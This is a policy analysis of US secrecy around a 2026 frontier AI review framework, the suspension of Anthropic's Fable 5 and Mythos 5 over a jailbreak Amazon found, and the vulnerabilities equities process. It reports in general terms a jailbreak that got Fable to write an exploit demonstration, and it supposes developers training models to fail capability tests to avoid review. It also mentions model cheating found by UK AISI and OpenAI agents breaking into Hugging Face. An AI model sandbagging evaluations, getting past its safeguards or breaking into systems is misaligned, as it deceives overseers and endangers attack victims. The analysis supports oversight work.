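On August 3, a White House official told reporters that the voluntary framework required by section 3(b) was finished, but declined to describe it. The official said that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone", according to the *Complaint* (2026) in a lawsuit later filed by the nonprofit Protect Democracy. The next day, the administration went over the framework with selected companies. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* reported that only companies taking part in the process would get the details.

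OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia were among the companies that attended. *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reports that various smaller companies were also there, but *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (Nolan, 2026) cites a source who said only a handful of companies were in the room when officials discussed the framework.

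Outsiders know about the framework's contents only from people who were briefed. By their accounts, a covered frontier model must be closed-source, have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose a national security risk. The framework apparently does not clearly define the last two conditions. Officials from across the administration carry out the review, and no single agency runs it. The government holds the model in a high-security environment, logs access in detail and limits which employees may use it. Nolan took this to mean that a company's own staff might lose some access to their model during the review. That would be a significant safeguard, because companies often use powerful models internally long before they release them.

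Officials reportedly asked for models as close to launch as possible. This lets testers examine a version closer to the one that will be released, but it leaves the company less time to change the model if the testers find a problem. To measure the model's full ability, the testers would also need the company to switch off the model's safeguards.

The framework doesn't cover open-weight models, including the Chinese models that CAISI and UK AISI tested in July and any American model whose developer publishes the weights. Mitchell (2026) reported in *SCOOP* on August 5 that officials were considering whether to extend the framework to these models. But it would be difficult to extend a voluntary review to a company in Beijing, and a review can't limit the use of weights that people have already downloaded.

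The list of participants also remained secret. *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported on August 27 that the NSA's deputy director did not name the companies taking part.

### The records suit

On August 7, Protect Democracy asked four federal bodies under the Freedom of Information Act for the framework's text, the names of the participants and the legal authority for the program. It also asked about GOLD EAGLE, the clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities that the same order created. The group said in its complaint that it was not seeking the classified benchmarks or thresholds.

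By September 1 none of the four had produced a record, and Protect Democracy sued. Its *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Plaintiff’s Motion* (2026) argued that the documents would lose their value if they arrived late. New models were passing through the review every few weeks, and California's legislature was about to vote on AI standards without having seen the federal ones.

The government then released 132 pages, nearly all blanked out. Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, found little in them except that two White House technology officials were part of the conversation. Later in September the two sides reached an agreement on producing documents, and Protect Democracy narrowed its request. But on October 30 the administration declined to hand over the key records, as The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release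 Information on AI Testing Framework* reported.

Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026), an article on a small news site, describes the refusal letter and the index that came with it. The government withheld all 30 records it had found, 60 pages in total:

- The framework itself is a seven-page document dated July 31. The government cited national security, a 2015 law on sharing cybersecurity information, and the exemption for presidential communications, internal deliberations and legal advice.
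- A seven-page draft of an executive order, dated May 24, is the record that the government identified as covering the program's legal authority. The government withheld it under the exemption for deliberations and legal advice.
- The other 28 records are messages to AI companies naming trusted partners that could use a covered model before release. The government argued that these names came from the companies' confidential customer lists.

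The oldest of those messages dates from June 25, five weeks before the framework, so officials were approving partners for particular models before they had finished writing the rules.

The national security claim is hard to reconcile with the August statement that the framework was unclassified, because that exemption covers only properly classified information. Perhaps the official was mistaken in August, or was describing only part of the document. Officials may also have classified it later, which President Obama's order on classification permits, under stricter procedures, even after someone has requested a record. The letter's reported warning of "grave damage to national security" matches the wording for neither Secret ("serious" damage) nor Top Secret ("exceptionally grave" damage). If the whole framework is classified, the company employees who received it should have had clearances.

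The other exemption claims vary in strength. Protecting customer lists is a plausible reason to withhold the partners' names, and a draft order containing legal advice is a typical deliberative document. The deliberations exemption fits the framework much less well, because the framework was finished and officials had gone over it with outside companies. Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on any of these claims.

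### Whether allies have access

No public evidence shows that allied governments receive results from the NSA's benchmark, and Section 3 doesn't mention those governments. In August, Axios could not establish whether a foreign government could become a trusted partner; the European Union declined to comment, and Britain did not respond. In October, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI* (Conner, 2026) still listed as open whether the framework prevents companies from sharing models with foreign governments.

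Britain can still learn about American models through UK AISI's own tests, but these don't give it access to the NSA's findings. The NSA could pass a finding to British intelligence through their existing secret channels without the public knowing. Even then, a cleared British intelligence officer might not be able to share it with the engineers at UK AISI.

UK AISI now gets models early, but it might also have to wait up to 30 days while American officials examine a model if the US government counts it as one of the "other trusted partners". Companies and allies can't plan for this delay without seeing the rules.

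### Would published thresholds let developers tune to the test?

The administration has offered little public argument for keeping the framework secret. The closest thing to a defense is the argument in a Semafor column that the framework gives the government a head start on offensive and defensive cyber capabilities, which it would want to keep private anyway. A fuller case would rest on three premises, about developers, attackers and the government's own methods.

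The premise about developers is that they will tune their models to any threshold they can see. Suppose a model becomes covered when it completes 20 of the 32 steps in a simulated attack. A developer that wanted to avoid review could train its model to stop at step 19, or to fail on that simulation while remaining dangerous elsewhere. The benchmark score would then reflect the developer's tuning rather than the model's ability. A secret threshold makes this harder, because the developer doesn't know how much ability to hide.

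The White House briefed the companies with the most skill and the strongest motive to train a model to fail a test. The Washington Examiner opinion article *The White House gave Big Tech an AI cheat sheet* objected that a few large firms will know the standards and can act accordingly while everyone else guesses. The briefing may not have included the classified threshold, in which case even the participants can't tell whether a model will be covered, and it is hard for them to schedule a release or decide when to call the NSA. A developer that wants to avoid a voluntary review can also decline to submit its model, which is much easier than training it to fail.

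The framework disadvantages smaller companies more. Nolan reported that small and open-source developers fear it will lead customers to prefer closed models that look "government-approved". Some companies that work with open weights didn't know whether they could submit a model. Companies outside the review do face fewer obstacles when trying to catch up. But a bank choosing between two suppliers may well prefer the one whose model the government has examined, even though the bank can't find out what the examination involved.

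Frazier and Rozenshtein had made a related point about the May draft, arguing that an opaque NSA benchmark, combined with a government role in choosing trusted partners, would let officials favor some companies over others. They still thought the security benefits outweighed that risk. Their judgment is reasonable for the benchmark, since companies could tune their models to a public one, but it gives no reason to hide the rules for joining the program.

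### Would published scores guide attackers?

If the NSA announced that one model could take control of industrial equipment for $300 and that rival models usually failed, attackers would know which model to use. If the model were unreleased, the announcement could also encourage a foreign intelligence service to steal it. The premise behind the secrecy is therefore partly right, especially for detailed results about a product that its maker has not yet patched.

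But attackers can test a released model themselves, and a well-funded group probably will. Defenders are more likely to depend on someone else's results. A hospital's security team, for example, doesn't have the time or equipment to evaluate every new model. UK AISI's December announcement about OpenAI's newest models gave British organisations a reason to act without revealing the exploit or the jailbreak to attackers.

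The Kimi K3 assessment also makes this premise a less convincing explanation for the halt on CAISI's publications. Anyone could download that model, and the published assessment found that its safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks. That result could be very useful to a criminal choosing a model, but the government evidently decided that the warning was worth the risk. A defender of the halt could answer that attackers already had K3, whereas they cannot yet use an unreleased American model. That is a good reason to delay publishing a model's score until its release, but a poor reason to withhold it afterwards.

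### Does test content reveal government methods?

The premise about the government's methods is the most convincing. To test whether a model can break into a well-defended network, the NSA might use techniques it has seen foreign states use, unpatched vulnerabilities, or copies of real government systems. An adversary who read the test could learn which of its own methods the NSA had detected and which American systems the agency worried about. Changing a few names in the test would not help much, because the sensitive part might be the order of the attack steps.

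Secrecy also makes it easier for a bad test to stay in use. Aya Ibrahim argued in the AI Now Institute's *the new secret white house ai rulebook* that the public can't scrutinize the quality or relevance of benchmarks it can't see. This objection is serious because an evaluator that missed the kind of cheating UK AISI found would report the wrong score. The NSA can have outside experts with security clearances check its work, but the order doesn't require it to.

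In its complaint, Protect Democracy contrasts this secrecy with the response to the Hugging Face incident of July 2026, in which OpenAI's agents broke into a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI and independent evaluators published detailed analyses within about six weeks. Other evaluators could use these to learn what had gone wrong, but they can't find out whether the government's review tests for the same failure. The comparison is imperfect because OpenAI was explaining an accident, while the NSA would be exposing tests it still uses. But the government could name the kinds of failure it tests for without releasing the tests.

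The premise also doesn't apply to the framework document. A foreign spy would learn very little about how the NSA breaks into networks from rules about how to submit a model, who may log in and how long the review lasts.

### Test items, criteria and results

Much of the dispute becomes easier to settle if test items, criteria and results are treated separately. The examples in this table are invented.

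| | Example | Best reason for secrecy | Main cost of secrecy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test items | A copy of a defended network, with the answer key | They may reveal what the NSA knows, and developers could train on them | Outsiders can't find mistakes in the test |
| Criteria | A model is covered if it takes over such a network unaided in half its attempts | Developers may aim to stop just short | Companies can't plan, and favoritism is hard to detect |
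| Results | A named model succeeded in 12 of 20 attempts | They may help attackers before a repair is ready | The developer can't fix the model, and defenders can't prepare |

The case for secrecy is strongest for the test items, and hardly anyone in the dispute is asking for them. The NSA could keep them secret and still publish what the tests cover, much as exam boards publish a syllabus but withhold the questions. It could also release old items once they no longer reveal anything sensitive, so that outsiders could judge the quality of the tests.

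The case for secret criteria is much weaker. If developers respond to a well-chosen public threshold by stopping just below it, the threshold has served its purpose, because a model that truly falls short of it is less dangerous. Officials who still fear that developers will tune models to the threshold could publish a general description of the capability and keep the exact cutoff secret. Critics of the framework differ on how much they want published. Protect Democracy left the thresholds out of its request. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and 27 other groups, from the conservative Americans for Prosperity to the progressive Public Citizen, asked the president on September 9 to publish the framework's "standards, requirements, structure, and operational details", but accepted that there might be legitimate reasons to withhold some portions.

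Secrecy about results should depend on who is asking and when. A developer needs the result for its own model as soon as the testers have confirmed it, while the public can often wait until the model is repaired or released. For an open-weight model there may be no repair, because its developer can't change the copies that people have already downloaded. A prompt public warning is then one of the few useful things a government can offer.

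## The Fable 5 suspension

In June 2026, the US government forced Anthropic to withdraw its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, after officials concluded that users could get past Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic says officials told it their conclusion without putting the evidence in writing. The models were offline for 18 days. The trouble came partly from missing evidence and partly from disagreement about evidence that both sides probably had.

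### From release to restoration

On June 9, Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 only to selected organisations in Project Glasswing, its program for defensive cybersecurity. Both use the same underlying model, which is exceptionally good at finding and exploiting software flaws, but Fable 5 has strong safeguards and Mythos 5 has fewer. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, Anthropic says that the US government, UK AISI and private testers helped it attack Fable's safeguards before the launch, for thousands of hours in total. Nobody found a universal jailbreak, meaning one that unlocks a wide range of dangerous abilities.

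Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, tested Fable that same week. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon's researchers found a narrower jailbreak and promptly told Anthropic. On June 11, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the jailbreak on a call with White House officials about another subject, and they sent him to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Jassy told Bessent that the cyber capabilities of all the leading models, including those of Anthropic's rivals, were a concern. Officials then asked the NSA to review Amazon's finding. The NSA replied that Fable's guardrails could be removed, according to the WIRED report *Anthropic Is Still at Odds With the White House Over Claude* (2026).

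Accounts of June 12 differ. In Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), an Anthropic source says the government called at 1 p.m., cited a "national security threat" without details, and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down. An official says the administration had already spent hours that day trying to get Anthropic to withdraw Fable.

At 5:21 p.m., Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. The company now needed a license to give either model to any foreign national anywhere, including its own employees, and faced criminal and civil penalties if it disobeyed. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it shut both models off for everyone that night.

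Anthropic's engineers went to Washington and spent the next two weeks working with officials from several agencies. According to a US official in Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026), the company first proposed changes it thought were sufficient, but CAISI and the NSA disagreed. Wingrove and Metz (2026) reported in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* that on June 26 Lutnick let Mythos 5 return to "certain trusted partners". Fable 5 still needed approval from the Pentagon and the NSA. Lutnick lifted the controls on both models on June 30, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day.

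### The administration's account

Officials described the order as a last resort. David Sacks wrote that a trusted partner of both the government and Anthropic had found the jailbreak, and that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) quotes Sacks's charge that the company "prioritized the continued offering of the consumer model over safety".

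*Inside What Led the White House to Slap Export Controls on Anthropic* (Politico, 2026) cites a White House official who said they felt they had "proof" after the NSA had looked at Amazon's findings. Amodei asked for more time and information but did not commit to withdrawing the model, and Bessent told him that this was a "bad decision". Although this account comes from the administration's side, it confirms that the company asked for more information before the order arrived.

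Another official told Fox Business, in *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, that the company had responded recklessly. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the government would not have issued the order if Anthropic had fixed the problem or paused access, "rather than dismissing as isolated" what Amazon had found. In Axios' *They screwed us* (2026), an official said that Anthropic knew a jailbreak was possible and released Fable anyway. Anthropic said it had the government's explicit approval, though another source close to the company said only that the government did not object.

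The complaint about Anthropic's response has some merit, because Amazon had told the company about the jailbreak directly. But Fable was only two days old when Jassy spoke to Bessent, so Anthropic can't have had long to act.

Officials had also begun to distrust Anthropic before Fable's release. It had given a South Korean telecommunications company access to Mythos, and the administration suspected that company of having ties to China. Duncan (2026), in *Lawmakers demand answers on the administration's Anthropic restrictions*, reported that officials considered export controls then but held off when Anthropic revoked the access. Anthropic was also fighting the Pentagon in court over the company's refusal to allow certain military uses of its models. Albergotti (2026), in *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*, reported that the June order came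 partly from suspicions that a China-linked group had accessed Mythos. An Anthropic spokesperson said that the White House had never raised this with the company.

### How serious was the jailbreak?

According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Amazon's technique got Fable to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the vulnerability. Anthropic tried the same tasks on weaker models. Many, including its own Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested, even the small Haiku 4.5, could produce the exploit demonstration.

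Some outside experts agreed with the company. Katie Moussouris, chief executive of Luta Security, read Amazon's report at Anthropic's invitation and told Axios that the researchers had asked questions any normal defender would ask. More than 80 security executives and experts signed an open letter asking the government to lift the order.

Anthropic's comparison is good evidence that the answers Amazon obtained were not especially dangerous. It is weaker evidence about how dangerous the technique is, because a method that gets past the safeguards on easy tasks might also work on hard ones that only a model like Mythos can do. Anthropic says the technique exposed no such ability, but its account doesn't list the harder tasks it tried. An administration official told Axios that rival models did not surpass Mythos's level of capability. If that is right, a small gap in Fable's safeguards could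 matter more than a large gap in a weaker model's. The NSA may therefore have been right that the safeguards were vulnerable, and Anthropic may have been right that the technique had not yet produced anything harmful.

During the talks, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. This figure is little evidence of how well it blocks other techniques, and the classifier also stops a larger number of harmless coding requests. Blocked requests go to Opus 4.8, one of the models that could find the same vulnerabilities. If officials were worried about the particular answers in Amazon's report, the classifier helps little unless Opus 4.8's own safeguards block those answers too. It makes more sense if officials were worried about people gaining access to Fable's greater abilities.

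CAISI's researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, agreed that they are "extraordinarily strong". If this praise covers the old safeguards, it seems at odds with the decision to suspend the model. CAISI may have meant that the safeguards were strong overall despite one serious gap, but outsiders can't tell from a two-word quotation in Anthropic's own announcement.

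### Who received which part

The table applies the five parts of a finding to this case.

| Part | Government | Anthropic | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existence | June 11, from Amazon | Apparently by June 11, from Amazon | June 12, from Anthropic |
| Severity | The NSA's view by June 12 | Nothing in writing from the government on June 12 | Anthropic's view on June 12, with test results on June 30 |
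| Elicitation | June 11, in Amazon's report | By June 12, in what it believed was the same report | A general description only |
| Hazardous content | Probably with Amazon's report | By June 30 at the latest | Withheld |
| Remedy | Reviewed Anthropic's fixes during June | Built the new classifier before June 30 | In use from July 1 |

Anthropic therefore probably had Amazon's raw evidence when the order arrived. But it did not have the government's assessment of how serious that evidence was, the reasons for that assessment, or confirmation that Amazon's report was the government's whole case. In its statement that night, Anthropic said it had received "only" verbal evidence from the government, and it argued against a report it "believed" was the basis of the order. If the order was instead based on the NSA's own tests or on intelligence about China, Anthropic's statement did not address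 the government's actual reasons.

Withholding the exact technique and the exploit code from the public was sensible and did little harm. The lack of an official severity assessment did more harm, because the public's first account came from the company with the strongest interest in playing the problem down. On June 12, Anthropic described the vulnerabilities as minor and previously known, and did not mention the exploit demonstration it included in its June 30 account. In that later account, Anthropic gave good reasons to think the demonstration was unimportant, but readers of the first statement didn't know there was anything to dispute.

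### What a written summary would have settled

On June 12, officials could have provided a one-page technical summary that identified the report, stated what the NSA had reproduced, and explained whether the technique gave access to abilities that weaker models lack. They might have written, to invent an example, that the NSA had bypassed the safeguards in 14 of 20 attempts and had three times obtained an exploit that GPT-5.5 could not produce. Sharing those numbers would not have revealed the jailbreak or the exploits, and Anthropic could have checked them or conceded the point.

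The summary would also have had to explain why the order covered Mythos 5. A jailbreak of Fable's safeguards is a poor reason to restrict a model that already had fewer safeguards and went only to selected organisations. Concern about who those organisations were would be a better reason, and it is consistent with Mythos 5 returning first, to partners the government had approved. A better classifier for Fable would address the jailbreak, but the concern about organisations would require a stricter customer list for Mythos. Because the order covered both models without explanation, the company had to work out which problem it was meant to fix.

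Engineers also needed to know what would count as a repair. Herrera and Nolan report that, according to press accounts, officials wanted guardrails nobody could bypass, which many security experts consider impossible for any current model. A stated target, such as blocking the reported technique in 99% of attempts, might have spared Anthropic the first set of changes that CAISI and the NSA rejected, though nobody can say how many days this would have saved.

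Even with a good summary, officials and the company could have disagreed about whether to withdraw the model. Officials saw a gap in the safeguards of an unusually dangerous model, while the company saw routine defensive work, and the industry had no common scale for the severity of a jailbreak. Anthropic, Amazon and others began drafting one only afterwards. But the summary would have narrowed the dispute to whether the model should be withdrawn, and CAISI or an outside expert could then have helped to answer that question.

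### Acting before the evidence can be shared

The administration could reply that it faced an emergency. Fable was publicly available, and a working jailbreak can spread within hours. If a China-linked group was already using it, waiting for a carefully written summary would have given the group more time, and the summary might have revealed how American intelligence knew about the group. A suspension can also be reversed, unlike a successful attack on a hospital or a bank. Judge Warren used similar reasoning when he stopped *The Progressive* from publishing.

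This is a good argument for acting on the first night, but a much weaker one for not putting the basis in writing afterwards, especially since the central evidence came from a private company that had already shared it with Anthropic. If part of the case was classified, officials could have described the rest and briefed any suitably cleared employees on the classified part.

The suspension also hurt defenders. Nolan (2026), in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*, reports that a British member of parliament said hospitals, companies and researchers in Britain had been using Fable before the shutdown. Nolan also quotes Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, warning that the order could discourage AI companies from being open with the government about their models. It could also discourage outside testers from sharing their findings with officials.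 Amazon found a weakness and told the developer, then mentioned it to officials. This led to the worldwide shutdown of a product made by a company in which Amazon had invested at least $13 billion. Another company in that position may decide to tell only the developer.

It is also unclear how much the government knew when it acted. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export control bureau, told a House committee in July that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks (S&P Global, 2026). When asked whether the bureau had done its own analysis, he pointed to CAISI. If the evaluation began with Amazon's report, the government had about a day to complete it. Officials may have had earlier results from the testing before Fable's launch, but they have not published any.

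### A directive the government never published

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which tells one company that it now needs an export license. The government normally keeps these letters private and has often used them to stop chip sales to China. Because it did not publish this one, lawyers spent the first days guessing at its legal basis. On June 15, Rozenshtein wrote that he thought the authority was plausible but the facts were unclear. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* discussed the power to control exports that might contribute to weapons of mass destruction.

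Bloomberg published a copy of Lutnick's letter to Anthropic on June 16. In it, Lutnick relied on a power over emerging technologies and on a rule about exports that might reach foreign military intelligence services. News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a Bloomberg story, reported that he gave no basis for why the restrictions were necessary. He did name a legal risk, diversion to military intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia, but gave no facts showing that it existed.

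Lawyers raised further objections once they could read the letter. The main objection in Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* is that a user who sends a prompt and gets an answer never receives the model itself, so Anthropic may not have exported anything. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) adds that the Commerce Department had advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote access to software was not an export. However, the law firm accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave the department some factual basis for fearing foreign military use. On June 23, a week before Lutnick withdrew the order, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn it.

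The order's stated restriction also differed from its purpose, which the letter did not disclose. The letter allowed Americans to keep using both models, although the jailbreak would have worked just as well for an American criminal. According to Axios, when Amodei called Lutnick to say that the order effectively meant taking the models offline, Lutnick replied that this was the goal.

Members of Congress could not get the evidence from the letter either. On June 18, two Democrats and two Republicans in the House asked Lutnick for the technical evaluations. They also asked whether other models had the same capability and whether the developer had received the factual basis and a chance to fix the problem. They offered in *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026) to hear the answers in a classified meeting if necessary, so secrecy alone was no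 reason to refuse them. Just Security argued that the department could end the speculation by publishing guidance on the threat, the steps needed to remove it, and the likelihood that other models had similar weaknesses. The department could provide both the answers and the guidance without publishing a jailbreak.

### What Anthropic promised

When Lutnick lifted the controls, he cited Anthropic's commitments to detect and address security risks proactively, work with the government on protocols for current and future releases, and report malicious activity. Anthropic published a fuller list. For models that significantly advance capabilities relevant to national security, it promised to give the government early access to the model and its safeguards, and to assign staff to work with the testers. It also promised to notify officials of significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse, let them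 test the safeguards it builds in response, and show them its threat reports before publication. Finally, it committed computing power and staff to joint research, and agreed to help develop a voluntary industry-wide standard.

These promises should help findings move from the company to the government. But Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the controls if circumstances change or Anthropic breaks its commitments. Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) points out that Lutnick's letter sets no criteria for doing so and guarantees no notice, hearing or appeal. Officials have not publicly promised to tell Anthropic in writing what they found if the NSA finds the next jailbreak, though Anthropic has promised to help them test the repair.

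## The vulnerabilities equities process

The US government has had written rules since at least 2010 for deciding whether to tell a company about a flaw in ordinary software. A zero-day is a flaw that the software's maker doesn't know about and so hasn't patched. When an agency such as the NSA or the FBI finds one, it can tell the maker, which will probably fix it for everyone, or keep it secret and use it to break into the computers of foreign spies and criminals. Agencies make that choice through the vulnerabilities equities process, named for the equities, or competing government interests, that they weigh.

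The choice is difficult because everyone uses the same software. If the NSA can use a Windows flaw to break into a laptop in Pyongyang, a criminal can use it to break into a hospital's computers in Leeds, and a patch stops both. Rob Joyce, the White House cybersecurity coordinator in 2017, argued that the government still needs some of these flaws to use against "extremely capable actors" whose activities might otherwise go unnoticed (National Cryptologic Foundation, 2017).

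The process began in secret. The U.S. government released an early policy, *Commercial and Government Information Technology and Industrial Control Product or System Vulnerabilities* (2015), only after the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, sued for it, and the released version had passages blacked out. The White House published the current charter in November 2017. By then a group called the Shadow Brokers had leaked NSA hacking tools, and Dark Reading (2017) reported that technology experts were demanding more openness.

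### From submission to decision

Under the process's charter, *Vulnerabilities Equities Policy and Process for the United States Government* (2017), agencies should tell a product's maker about a flaw unless the government has a demonstrable and overriding interest in using the flaw.

Suppose an NSA team is testing a new AI model, and the model finds a flaw in the remote-access software that a water company uses. The flaw is new and not publicly known, so the team must submit it to the process's executive secretariat and recommend either disclosing it or restricting knowledge of it to the government. The NSA also runs the secretariat, so one part of the agency would be submitting the flaw to another.

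The secretariat has one business day to notify the other agencies. Any agency that claims an interest then has five business days to agree or object. If the NSA wants to keep the flaw and the Department of Homeland Security objects on behalf of water companies, their experts have seven business days to reach agreement. If they fail, the case goes to the Equities Review Board.

The board has members from ten departments and agencies: Defense (including the NSA), Homeland Security, Justice (including the FBI), State, Treasury, Commerce, Energy, the CIA, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, and the White House budget office. It meets monthly, or sooner if necessary, and votes by majority when it can't reach consensus. An agency with an interest in the flaw can appeal the decision to the National Security Council system, but the software's maker can't, because it doesn't know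 about the review.

If the board decides to disclose a flaw, an agency should tell the maker within seven business days where possible. A disputed case could take about eight weeks even without an appeal: 13 business days of discussion, up to a month's wait for the board, and seven more business days. If the board instead restricts information about the flaw, it must reconsider every year until the government discloses the flaw or someone else makes it public.

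The charter also gives the board options between disclosing a flaw and keeping it secret. Agencies can share protective advice without describing the flaw, limit their own use of it, tell allied governments about it at a classified level, or alert the maker indirectly.

### What the board weighs

The charter divides the considerations into four groups:

- **Defense.** How widely people use the product, how likely attackers are to find the flaw, how much damage they could do with it, and whether users would actually install a patch.
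- **Intelligence, law enforcement and operations.** How useful the flaw is to the government, whether another method would work, and whether disclosure would reveal how agencies operate.
- **Commerce.** What would happen to the government's relations with industry if people learned that it had known about the flaw.
- **International partnerships.** What would happen to its relations with other countries in the same circumstances.

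The charter assigns no weights to these considerations, so two boards could reasonably reach different decisions about the same flaw. The commercial and international groups are also narrower than their names suggest, since both concern the government's embarrassment if others learn that it knew about the flaw. The harm an attack would do to companies and foreign hospitals belongs under defense. The board must weigh that harm against an operation that the intelligence agencies can describe in much more detail.

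### What outsiders can count

The charter calls for an annual report with an unclassified summary. Since 2019, federal law has also required a yearly report to Congress's intelligence committees. According to the text at Congress.wiki, that report must have an unclassified appendix stating how many flaws the government disclosed through the process and how many of those it knows the makers have patched.

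The first public count, in the Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *FY23 VEP Annual Report Unclassified Appendix*, shows that the government disclosed 39 flaws in fiscal year 2023. Of these, 29 were new submissions and ten were cases from earlier years that the board reconsidered. The intelligence agencies could not supply the number of patches because they don't collect it. Without that number, neither Congress nor the agencies can tell how often disclosure achieves its main purpose, which is to get flaws repaired.

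The ten reconsidered cases show that a decision to keep a flaw isn't always permanent, and that the government had known about those flaws since at least the previous year. The number of flaws it still keeps is classified. In 2015, the NSA said it had historically disclosed 91% of the flaws that went through its internal review. If that share applied to the whole government in 2023, 39 disclosures would imply about four flaws withheld. But the NSA did not say how long it had used the flaws before disclosing them, and its percentage excludes any flaw that never entered the review.

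### EternalBlue

The best-known failure involves EternalBlue, an NSA tool that exploited a flaw in the way Windows computers share files. Former NSA employees told the *Washington Post* in 2017 that the agency had used it for more than five years. The agency warned Microsoft after learning that someone had stolen the tool, and Microsoft released a patch on March 14, 2017. The Shadow Brokers published EternalBlue a month later. On May 12, hackers whom the US government later linked to North Korea used it to spread WannaCry, a program that locked the files on more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries. WannaCry disrupted at least a third of the hospital trusts in England. The NotPetya attack in June, which spread partly through the same flaw, did more financial damage.

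Earlier disclosure would have given victims years to install the patch before WannaCry, instead of two months, and made EternalBlue much less useful once it was stolen. It would not have saved everyone, since many victims did not install the patch in the two months they had. The NSA presumably weighed the chance that a rival would discover the same flaw. But an agency can easily underestimate the risk of theft, because it has to judge its own security.

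### The San Bernardino iPhone and the exemptions

After a mass shooting in San Bernardino, California, in December 2015, the FBI wanted to open an iPhone that one of the attackers had used. Apple refused to write software to help. In March 2016, the FBI paid an outside company for a tool that opened the phone. In April, the bureau said it had bought the use of the tool but not the details of how it worked, and so had nothing to submit for review. Apple never learned about the flaw through the process, although other iPhones may have had it too.

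The 2017 charter left this gap open. It exempts flaws that are covered by agreements with partners or involve sensitive operations, with the details in a classified annex. A nondisclosure agreement with a seller can therefore keep a flaw out of the review. Agencies report their exempt flaws to the board's chair and give the other members only the totals. Zero Day's *U.S. Government Disclosed 39 Zero-Day Vulnerabilities in 2023, Per First-Ever Report* notes that the classified report to Congress must also include the number of excluded flaws. An agency can avoid the board by buying a tool instead of developing one, and sellers have a reason to insist on secrecy because a patch would make their product useless.

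Nobody outside the government reviews individual decisions. The board has no seat for software makers, hospitals or independent researchers. The charter is executive policy, so a president can change it. In 2016, the former White House officials Ari Schwartz and Rob Knake proposed moving the secretariat from the NSA to the Department of Homeland Security and forbidding agencies to sign agreements that prevent disclosure. A 2017 bill would have written the process into law, but Congress passed only the reporting requirement.

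### How likely is someone else to find the flaw?

The case for keeping a flaw depends heavily on whether anyone else will find it. Suppose others find a given flaw with probability *r* each year. The chance that nobody finds it in one year is 1 − *r*, and the chance that nobody finds it in *t* years is (1 − *r*) multiplied by itself *t* times. The chance that someone does find it is therefore:

1 − (1 − *r*)^*t*

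Two research teams published very different estimates of *r* in 2017. Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart of the RAND Corporation, a research institute, obtained data on about 200 zero-day exploits that a private group had held. They estimated that outsiders would discover and disclose about 5.7% of such a collection within a year. Trey Herr, Bruce Schneier and Christopher Morris studied more than 4,300 flaws in widely used software, including web browsers and Android, and estimated that 15% to 20% were also discovered by someone else within a year. The last row of the table uses an invented rate for comparison.

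| Yearly rate *r* | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 5 years | After 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.7% (RAND) | 6% | 11% | 25% | 44% |
| 15% (Herr and colleagues, low) | 15% | 28% | 56% | 80% |
| 20% (Herr and colleagues, high) | 20% | 36% | 67% | 89% |
| 50% (invented) | 50% | 75% | 97% | Over 99% |

EternalBlue stayed secret for at least five years. RAND's estimate implies about a 25% chance that someone else will find a flaw kept that long, while the other team's estimate implies a chance between 56% and 67%. If an agency holds 50 flaws, others will find about three of them in a year by RAND's estimate and between eight and ten by the other team's.

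The estimates differ partly because the teams counted different things. RAND's exploits were closer to what the NSA might keep, since someone had already turned them into working tools. But RAND could count a rediscovery only when it became public, so it missed cases where a foreign intelligence service found the same flaw and kept it secret. Its figure therefore probably understates the risk that an adversary has found the flaw. Herr and his colleagues studied bugs in products that many people were searching, often for rewards, and some of those bugs would have been useless to a spy. Their figure may be too high for obscure or unusually subtle flaws.

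A constant rate is also a simplification. People tend to find easy flaws first, so one that has survived for eight years is probably harder to find than a new one. RAND found that exploits lasted 6.9 years on average, but a quarter lasted less than about 18 months and another quarter lasted more than nine years.

The formula also leaves out theft, so a board that considers only rediscovery will underestimate the danger. If an agency had a hypothetical 2% chance each year of losing a tool to theft, the five-year risk on RAND's estimate would rise from 25% to 33%.

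### What AI does to the rediscovery rate

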